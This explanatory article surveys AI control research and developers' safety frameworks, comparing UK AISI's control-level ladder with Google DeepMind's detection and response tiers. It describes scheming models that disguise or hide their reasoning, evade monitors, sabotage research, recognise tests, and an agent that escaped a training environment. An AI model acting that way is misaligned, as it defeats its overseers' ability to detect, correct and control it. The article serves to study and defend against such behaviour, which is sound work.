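# Roadmaps for controlling AI as its capability rises, and the breakthroughs superintelligence would need

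## What control means and why roadmaps divide it by capability

AI control is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals differ from what its developers intended. Since late 2023, AI companies and government researchers have published roadmaps that divide this problem into capability levels, which are bands of AI ability, each with its own requirements. When a model reaches a new level, it needs stronger safeguards, and its developer needs better evidence that the safeguards work. Roadmap writers generally expect known methods to work up to some level of capability. They expect those methods to fail for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human experts in practically all cognitive domains, unless research produces something new.

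### Control, alignment and scheming

A shop owner can guard against theft by hiring an honest cashier. The owner can also set up checks that limit how much a dishonest cashier could take, such as recording every sale on the register, requiring a second signature for refunds, and having somebody count the drawer at closing. Hiring an honest cashier corresponds to *alignment*, which is safety that comes from an AI having the goals and dispositions its developers intend. The checks correspond to *control*, which is safety that comes from limiting what an AI can do, and which should hold even if the AI has bad goals. Most owners do both because they know they can misjudge people.

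Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recommend the same combination. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* describes control as a conservative complement to alignment, since the designers of the safeguards assume that the model may be working against them. Many of the measures are familiar from ordinary security work, such as having a person approve consequential actions, keeping sensitive resources out of reach, and letting the operator shut a deployment down if something looks wrong. Others are particular to AI, such as monitoring the reasoning that an agent (an AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision) produces as it works.

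The reason for the conservative assumption is *scheming*, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides that it is doing so. Good behavior under test is weak evidence about a model that can tell a test from real use, just as a supervised shift reveals little about a cashier who steals only when nobody is looking. The institute's researchers cite work indicating that AI systems might conceal their strategies in this way, but that work does not show that models in everyday use do so. A practical advantage of control is that a developer can apply it without knowing whether a model is scheming.

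To test its safeguards, the developer pits a red team against a blue team. The red team plays the adversary, preparing a model to get around the safeguards and cause harm, while the blue team runs the monitoring and other defenses. If even a model built for attack cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has some grounds for deploying the ordinary model. The developer then uses the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case for a model that edits code inside a closed network gives little assurance about the same model with an open internet connection, and none about a much more capable successor.

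Writers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 14* explains that AGI is about breadth, meaning that a system does well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as people do. Superintelligence is about level of ability, and definitions differ on how high that level must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports that some experts use the word for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, while others use it for AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. An AI could meet the first definition well before the second, so two people who both say that superintelligence is uncontrollable may mean quite different systems.

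### Why requirements rise with capability

Safeguards cost money and slow work down. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). That November, its rival Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building one, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it), according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Both companies were describing their own sacrifices, and neither article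 gives a figure for the loss. But a developer that stops while its competitors continue plainly gives something up, and few would do so for a model that posed no danger.

Weaker models do not need the strongest control measures. Earlier control research aimed for safeguards that could withstand the best attack strategies known to humans. UK AISI thinks near-term models are unlikely to find the best response to the safeguards around them, and argues that developers can use what they know about a model's limitations to design less demanding safeguards. This approach depends on developers being right about those limitations.

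*Governance of superintelligence* makes a political version of the point, warning that applying similar standards to technology far below superintelligence would dilute attention to the systems that most worry OpenAI's leaders, who wrote it. OpenAI's later post *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at about the level then available should face minimal extra regulation. OpenAI sells such AI, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The reasoning still seems sound to us as far as it goes, because a rule strict enough for superintelligence would be far too strict for a spelling checker.

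This leads to a conditional rule. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, sets it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). His worked example of what he calls a tripwire capability is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this capability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Developers may treat models without the capability as before.

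People can agree to the same rule even if they disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it ever will. Someone who expects it within a year expects the safeguards by then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects little more than some testing. Agreeing early also gives the developer time to build strong security and reliable refusals, which take a long time. Since no test can establish exactly when a model acquires an ability, the developer can leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near. A roadmap is, in effect, a series of these conditions in order of rising capability.

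Karnofsky acknowledges that nobody can fully rule out an ability, because a model that seems to lack it may show it when prompted differently or given better tools. He also acknowledges that such commitments suit harms a developer can prevent in advance better than harms that build up from many small incidents. He does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he thinks regulation, probably with international coordination, will have to take over. Some early commitments may also need an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is about to pull ahead.

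*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the problem of enforcement. It argues that a reasonable person writing such a rule in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, that models have since shown such behavior or come close, and that development continued anyway. No promise was broken, because nobody had made that commitment, but the example suggests how easily an industry can pass a loosely worded threshold when each step toward it is small.

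The rule also assumes that somebody can say what Y is, an assumption that matters directly for superintelligence. If nobody can, an if-then commitment becomes a commitment to stop.

### From Bostrom to Superalignment

The pairing of control with alignment predates the roadmaps by about a decade. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants. He began with the problem of getting an employee to do what the employer wants, and asked how an AI's developer could solve the same problem with the AI. Watching how the AI behaves would not be enough, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter.

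Bostrom's capability controls included "boxing" (limiting the AI's contact with the outside world), incentives to cooperate, and "stunting" (restricting the AI's abilities or information). He also proposed tripwires, which are tests that run without the AI's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Karnofsky uses "tripwire" differently, to mean a capability that obliges the developer to act. The encyclopedia entry *Motivation selection method* lists motivation selection methods ranging from specifying an AI's goals directly to less direct ways of arriving at good ones.

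Bostrom himself recognized that an AI stunted enough to be safe may be of little use, and that a strong one may infer a great deal from scraps of information. *Superintelligence 13* raises the further objection that boxing and stunting only delay the problem, because someone less careful will eventually build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the controlled one. The same notes concede that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could help its makers reach a more stable position. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains that either kind of method has to be in place before superintelligence arrives, because afterwards the AI could hold a decisive advantage over people.

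"Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI," OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which called for scientific and technical breakthroughs. Developers aligned their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. The company argued that this technique would stop working for superintelligence because people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. A footnote added that models might also behave differently once in use, or learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

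OpenAI responded with a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, give it vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and gave itself the same period to solve the core technical problems. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). To succeed, OpenAI would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

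The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had defined how to count the 20%. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed The New Yorker's finding that the true figure was around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

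OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly that they wanted rigorous testing of each new model, and they put less weight on theoretical work for models still far off. The company also said it had moved the researchers into its main research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered this choice defensible but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. We think the episode is better evidence about how reliable a company's voluntary pledge is than about whether four years would have been enough. It is poor evidence on the second question because the team had neither the time nor, by most accounts, the computers.

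OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), Sutskever's successor, still puts an automated AI researcher at the center of the company's work on alignment. He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By September 2026 agents were doing much of OpenAI's research, though Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers delegated to them. With mid-2027 some months away, OpenAI has built part of its automated researcher but, by Pachocki's account, has not made the breakthrough.

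OpenAI has since proposed limits on capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman call for labs to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for nobody to pass a capability threshold without showing that the safeguards are sufficient. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. As Constantin notes, the proposal does not state what the first limit should be or who would check compliance. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, and he has a point as long as nobody has put a number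 on the first one.

### Two claims

The roadmaps rest on two separate claims. The first is that known methods can keep AI under control up to some level of capability. UK AISI writes cautiously that control "may offer the potential" to reduce the risk from misaligned AI without fundamental research breakthroughs. The second is that superintelligence lies beyond that level. The institute's scale of control levels ends with models that are vastly better than humans at scheming. Its researchers argue that existing approaches are insufficient for these models and that only fundamental breakthroughs would work. OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about alignment in 2023.

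Some people reject the claim about superintelligence, which rests on argument because nobody can test safeguards on a system that does not yet exist. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought they call the dominance doctrine, whose followers expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. That prediction assumes that the system's operators will be able to control it. A rival school also expects rapid progress but predicts that humanity will lose control, because the techniques for keeping it will not be ready in time.

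## How two control roadmaps draw their levels

Two published roadmaps deal specifically with control. UK AISI released one in April 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and Redwood Research, which did much of the early work on control. That roadmap places models on a single ladder according to how well they could scheme. Google DeepMind's roadmap, released in June 2026, rates each model on two scales, one for its ability to avoid detection and one for its ability to cause harm.

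### Five fictional models on one ladder

In *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues imagine five models, M1 to M5, each more capable than the last. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents.) Each model defines an AI control level, or ACL, which sets how demanding the test of a developer's safeguards has to be. A restricted red team gives a fair test for a weak model, and the developer lifts the restrictions as models improve.

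Korbak (2025) explains the procedure in six steps in *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk from shortly before the paper came out. The developer first finds out what the model can do. Those abilities, especially how well the model works alone, shape the setting in which the developer uses it, including how closely people supervise it, how many copies run and how much is at stake. Abilities and setting together create particular risks, which determine the rules of the control evaluation, the contest between the red team and the blue team. Safeguards that pass the evaluation count as adequate, and the results supply the evidence for the safety case.

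UK AISI describes five levels but numbers them ACL-0 to ACL-5, which makes six. In the talk, Korbak covers five levels and calls the last two ACL-4 and ACL-5. The five fictional models therefore most likely stand for ACL-1 to ACL-5, with ACL-0 as a starting point for models that cannot scheme competently. The descriptions below follow that reading.

At ACL-1, a model can scheme only within the task in front of it. It may pick up a bad goal from conflicting instructions or a retrieved document, but training has not given it a lasting one. The developer relies mainly on capability tests to show what the model cannot do, and also runs a fairly easy control evaluation of ordinary safeguards, such as a closed environment and human approval for consequential actions.

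A model reaches ACL-2 when it can deliberately disguise its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Harmless-looking reasoning is then weaker evidence of harmless intent, so the developer needs test results showing that its monitoring works even when the model disguises its reasoning.

At ACL-3, the model has a new ability to form consistent goals during training. It carries these goals across tasks, and its copies have the same goals, so they can cooperate or spread a plan over time. Evidence from single tasks would not reveal this, so the developer also has to test for coordination.

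At ACL-4, a model can reason without writing anything out, which researchers call *latent reasoning*, so the developer has to judge it mainly by its actions. Passing a batch of separate test tasks is also no longer enough to show that the model is safe, because a capable schemer might behave well almost all the time and wait for a good opportunity. Korbak suggests adding simulations that estimate the risk from a model that picks the best possible moments to misbehave.

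An ACL-5 model is superintelligent. A developer could still use AI to help its red team and limit what the model can access, but Korbak regards these measures as a best effort that falls short of a proper control evaluation.

At the lowest levels, the main evidence of safety is therefore that the model lacks some ability, but at higher levels the model has that ability and the evidence has to come from the control evaluation.

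Korbak presents the sequence as one plausible path. A developer who expects abilities to arrive in a different order can apply the same six steps and draw different levels. An audience member pointed out that a model that has just learned to reason silently may still do it badly, so developers should not stop reading its written reasoning as soon as ACL-4 begins. Korbak agreed that the shift to silent reasoning might be gradual, thought a new model architecture could make it more abrupt, and said developers should run experiments to find out.

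UK AISI argues that developers already practice a basic form of control when they require human approval or run red-team exercises. Since each new model is usually only slightly more capable than the last, a developer can also revise its previous safety case instead of writing a new one. This depends on somebody noticing when a small increase in capability has moved a model to a new level.

### Two scales for Google's own agents

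Mary Phuong, Erik Jenner, Laurent Simon and colleagues wrote the *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) about controlling AI agents that Google uses internally. They label it version 0.1 and expect to change it as they gain experience.

In the talk *AI Control*, Phuong (2025) gives reasons to worry about a company's own agents in particular. Agents that do machine learning research may need model weights, large amounts of computing power and the code that trains the next generation of models. One person may soon manage tens or hundreds of these agents, too many to check every line they write. Phuong adds that a company will tend to give most of its work to whichever model is best at it, so if that model is misaligned, a large part of the company's AI workforce is misaligned at once. Human staff do not pose this problem in the same way.

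The roadmap is therefore designed for an agent that behaves like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Rohin Shah, who leads the laboratory's work on AGI safety and alignment, and Four Flynn, who runs security and privacy, offer a gentler comparison in *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026). They liken control to a driving instructor's second set of pedals. The instructor trusts the student but can still brake, and the student earns more freedom by driving well.

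A model's detection tier, from D1 to D4, depends on how well it can avoid detection. Today Google can learn a good deal by reading an agent's chain of thought. The chain of thought reveals less if the model realizes it is being monitored or can reason without visible text. Google would then have to look more closely at the agent's behavior and perhaps inspect the model's inner workings. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees with office keys*, the roadmap's diagram lists examples that run from monitoring the chain of thought, through more robust monitors and monitoring actions, to monitoring activations (the neural network's internal signals).

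How well a model can carry out an attack determines its prevention and response tier, from R1 to R3. The tiers differ mainly in whether the company can wait until after an action to respond. If an agent makes a small, reversible mistake, staff can read the record later and repair the damage. A major cyberattack leaves no time for that, so the system has to block it before it happens. The examples in the diagram go from delayed alerts to access control, and then to the ability to shut an agent down.

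The roadmap contains 15 safeguards, starting with the cheap ones. Real-time control over access is one of the more advanced. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports Flynn's explanation of why access is harder to manage for agents than for people. A company normally grants permissions by role, so a systems administrator can open things that a receptionist cannot. But a single agent may do the work of several roles in one afternoon. Flynn therefore wants permissions that change with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one job but not for another a few minutes later.

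Flynn told Kahn that Google was "pretty far underway" with the plan and already had parts of it in production, including some access control and monitoring of reasoning. The company hopes eventually to make the roadmap part of its Frontier Safety Framework, its wider rules for models with dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied a new model that October, has a section on AI control alongside sections on training and monitoring after launch.

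### Measuring whether the safeguards work

Google tracks three figures. *Coverage* is the fraction of the agents' activity that the company monitors. *Recall* is the fraction of misaligned behavior that it catches. *Time to response* is how long it takes to act.

An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a week and do something seriously wrong in 50 of them. The company monitors 90% of tasks, so if the bad ones are spread evenly, 45 of the 50 are monitored. If recall, measured only on monitored tasks, is 80%, the monitors catch 36 of those 45. The company misses 14 cases, five in unmonitored tasks and nine that the monitors failed to flag. Overall it catches 72%, which is 90% multiplied by 80%.

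Now suppose the company takes half an hour to respond. Of the 36 cases it catches, staff can reverse the changes in 30, but in the other six an agent permanently deletes data within seconds. Together with the 14 cases the company misses, 20 of the original 50 do lasting damage. Monitoring every task would catch four more cases, while blocking actions instantly would prevent the six deletions. The faster response helps more in this example, although it would probably also cost more and annoy more engineers.

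The example makes the company's task easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that bad actions are spread evenly across tasks, but an agent trying to avoid detection would favor the tasks that nobody monitored. The example also gives the total number of bad cases as 50, while a real company has no count of the ones it missed. The company has to estimate recall from drills in which it knows the right answer beforehand, and the estimate is less reliable if the drills are unrealistic.

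Google has tried part of this on its own agents. It built a prototype that reviews coding agents' work afterward and passes suspicious cases to people, and has used it to analyze a million coding tasks. According to Shah and Flynn, most of the flagged events did not come from hostile intent. More often, an agent had misunderstood its instructions or been too eager to reach the user's goal. Google used the results to build a live monitor for the Gemini Spark agent, so it can respond at once to problems such as accidental data deletion.

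This is useful evidence that control has everyday value, because an agent that deletes the wrong files does the same damage whatever its motives. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because Shah and Flynn do not give the number of flagged events or describe the minority that the innocent explanations did not cover. Such a review can also find only what its monitors detect, so it cannot rule out that an agent was hiding something well. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, Google DeepMind's view in June 2026 was that truly dangerous autonomous agents had not yet arrived. The review is consistent with that view but does not establish it.

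### One model on both roadmaps

Heron is a hypothetical coding agent that is very good at breaking into computer systems. It can word its written reasoning to mislead a reader, but it cannot do difficult work without writing its reasoning out, and it has no goals that last beyond the current task. This example assumes that tests can establish all this, which is a considerable assumption.

Heron belongs at ACL-2 because its most advanced scheming ability is disguising its reasoning. Its skill at breaking into systems does not raise its level, but the developer accounts for that skill in the other steps of the procedure, by considering the setting and the risks and making the control evaluation correspondingly harder. On DeepMind's scales, Heron is above the lowest detection tier, since reading its reasoning is no longer enough, and near the top of the response scale, since it could carry out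 a serious cyberattack. Google would see immediately that it needed to be able to block Heron's actions in real time, even though its monitoring could remain fairly simple.

Heron's successor can reason without writing anything down but still has no lasting goals. Google would raise the detection tier and leave the response tier unchanged. Korbak's ladder has no obvious place for this model, which has the ability that defines ACL-4 but not the one that defines ACL-3. A cautious developer could treat it as ACL-4 and accept some unnecessary expense, or repeat the six steps and draw a new level. Korbak's procedure allows new levels, but the published ladder is less helpful than two separate scales when abilities arrive out of order.

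However, DeepMind's scheme has no separate scale for lasting goals or cooperation between copies, so these affect a model's tiers only if they make the model harder to detect or more able to do harm. On the ladder they mark a level, so the developer has to consider them.

The roadmaps also differ in the systems they were written for. Korbak and colleagues used fictional models, which let them follow the argument all the way to superintelligence. Any developer can adapt the result, but nobody can check its upper levels against a real system. DeepMind has real agents, data from a million tasks, and engineers who complain about delays. Its scheme has therefore been used more in practice, though Google itself reports how well it works. Shah and Flynn suggest that the approach could serve as a model for the rest of the industry, which is plausible for large companies with their own security teams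 but less so for small ones.

Korbak and colleagues' roadmap ends in a safety case, while DeepMind's ends in a set of working safeguards. In Korbak's example of a safety case, the developer claims that an internal coding agent has at most a 1% probability of leaking secret data. Others can dispute that figure, and a company or regulator can decide that 1% is too high. DeepMind's list of 15 safeguards is easier to act on because an engineering team can start installing them right away, but a company could install all of them and still not know how much risk remained. The two roadmaps differ partly in emphasis, since Korbak and colleagues also give examples of suitable safeguards at each level, and Google also runs drills and measures recall. A company would do well to use the list to decide what to build and the safety case to decide whether it has built enough.

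### Where each roadmap stops

Korbak and colleagues set their limit at superintelligence. They argue that a convincing control safety case for a superintelligent agent will require research breakthroughs, essentially because a human red team could not find every attack open to such a model. They add that developers might eventually need another approach to misalignment. In the talk, Korbak advised pushing control "as far as it can go, but no further."

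The lower levels are unfinished too. UK AISI calls the paper an early sketch and says the field still needs a detailed justification of which evaluations suit which capabilities, and evaluations realistic enough to estimate how secure a deployment is. A developer that identified its model as ACL-3 would know roughly what to worry about, but there would be no agreed test for it to pass.

According to the *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, control can work as a line of defense only if DeepMind's ability to detect and prevent attacks exceeds its agents' ability to evade detection and carry them out. That condition could fail at any tier if a model improved faster than the safeguards around it. Research sabotage already makes this condition hard to meet. Shah told Kahn that an agent could sabotage research by presenting flawed results persuasively and hiding the flaws, and the roadmap lists this among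 the hardest harms to detect.

DeepMind also does not expect control to be enough by itself. Shah and Flynn call alignment the primary defense and control an additional layer. Phuong said in the 2025 talk that she expected control to give much stronger assurance than alignment in the near term, but that it does not help with the longer-term problem of aligning superhuman systems. She also worried that good control could make companies complacent, so that they deploy models they know are misaligned and still believe they are being safe.

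## What developers' safety frameworks require at each threshold

A control roadmap helps a company control an AI agent it has already decided to run. The company's safety framework, a public document that covers misuse by people as well as misbehavior by the AI, governs whether to train or release the model at all. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three are voluntary and rest on the same if-then idea, but they differ in what the company promises to do when a model reaches a level for which nobody yet knows adequate safeguards.

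### Anthropic's plan for itself and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December. It has four thresholds, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons. The other two bear on control and cover automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

A model crosses the misalignment threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has some skill at subterfuge and at pursuing goals unsupervised. At that point it could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model may be able to tamper with its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends partly on how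 people use it, so the same system might fall below it when helping with homework but above it when managing a training run.

The research threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models best and could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation.

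For each threshold Anthropic sets out its own plan and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish what its models can do and tend to do, how it monitors them, and how large it thinks the risk is | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind |
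| Automated research | Run ambitious security research projects; keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats; assess its models' alignment systematically; find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do; publish the results for outside review | Make a strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe; that the same holds for insiders, including the chief executive; and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

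Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on misalignment but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It is more guarded about automated research, where it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

As on Korbak's ladder, the developer's safety argument can rest at first on what the model cannot do. Later, the developer would combine restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants reviewers to consider that a model may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

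Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like. Its section on misalignment builds on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior, and unknown to the company, is very unlikely. If such misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on the models not being badly misaligned. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence that they are not badly misaligned.

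### What it means for progress to double

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI development grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a year. Over two years, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubled progress therefore means growing about 81-fold in one year.

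Making every researcher twice as productive may produce less than twice the progress, for instance if they still have to wait for the same computers.

The rate of progress must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose that chips become scarce and progress would slow to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but AI research assistants keep it at 9-fold. The assistants have doubled the rate, because 9-fold is two years of progress at 3-fold a year. But 9-fold is no faster than the historical rate, so the model has not crossed the threshold this way.

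Anthropic added this clarification in July 2026, reasoning that if other factors are slowing progress as fast as AI is speeding it up, the trend may well continue at the same pace. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also means AI could account for half of all progress, measured this way, without triggering the rule, unless it could also replace the company's researchers.

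In February, Anthropic defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

### From safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's earlier policies tied safeguards to a series of rising AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models. When it announced the first policy in 2023, it warned that ASL-4 might require methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to show that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically. In this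 first company framework, Anthropic already assumed that known methods would be enough for ASL-3 and that higher levels might need a breakthrough.

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Two months later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards while ASL-4 was still mostly undefined.

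Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the company's central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Its lower research threshold applied to models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Once a model reached it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them.

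On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, even though the rule did not yet require one.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, the first being that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. These uncertain results gave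 Anthropic little evidence to persuade governments or competitors.

The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clear, but found that they had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that the higher levels' requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. RAND, a research organization, grades the security of model weights on a scale whose top level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

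These reasons stem from a worry about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against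 a rival with weak safeguards, when stopping would harm the company most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. The delay it announced in November 2026 was one of these other cases, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists it among the company's voluntary actions.

The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. The goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, about three months early. Anthropic set the goal, chose the measure and judged the result itself.

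### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1 (April 2026), defines both critical and tracked capability levels. At a critical level, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra measures. Because a model can improve between rounds of tests, Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels and begins to prepare when a model reaches one.

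The February 2025 version of Google's safety framework addressed scheming by defining two levels of *instrumental reasoning*, which means working out steps that serve a further goal, such as avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task. A model reached the first level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. At this level, Google proposed having an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought. A model reached the second level if Google could not rule out the danger even with that monitor. Google was still researching safeguards for the second level and had none to propose.

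Version 3.1 has a level for stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities the older levels depended on. This fits the company's control roadmap, in which a model's detection tier rises as reading its reasoning becomes less informative.

For research automation, the 2025 versions of Google's framework distinguished two levels. At the first, a model substantially accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 rate. At the second, a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. In September 2025, Google extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models at these levels. This closed an important gap, since a model that does AI research can cause harm without being released.

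Google says it may wait until a model reaches the relevant level to decide on safeguards for abilities beyond the current frontier. It has not yet specified in its framework what would make a fully automated research team safe.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

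A model at the *High* threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have suitable security while developing such a model and adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

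A model's cyber ability affects how well developers can control it, as well as how much it could help criminals. OpenAI notes that a model able to get past its closed test environments and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it widely uses a model with High cyber ability internally.

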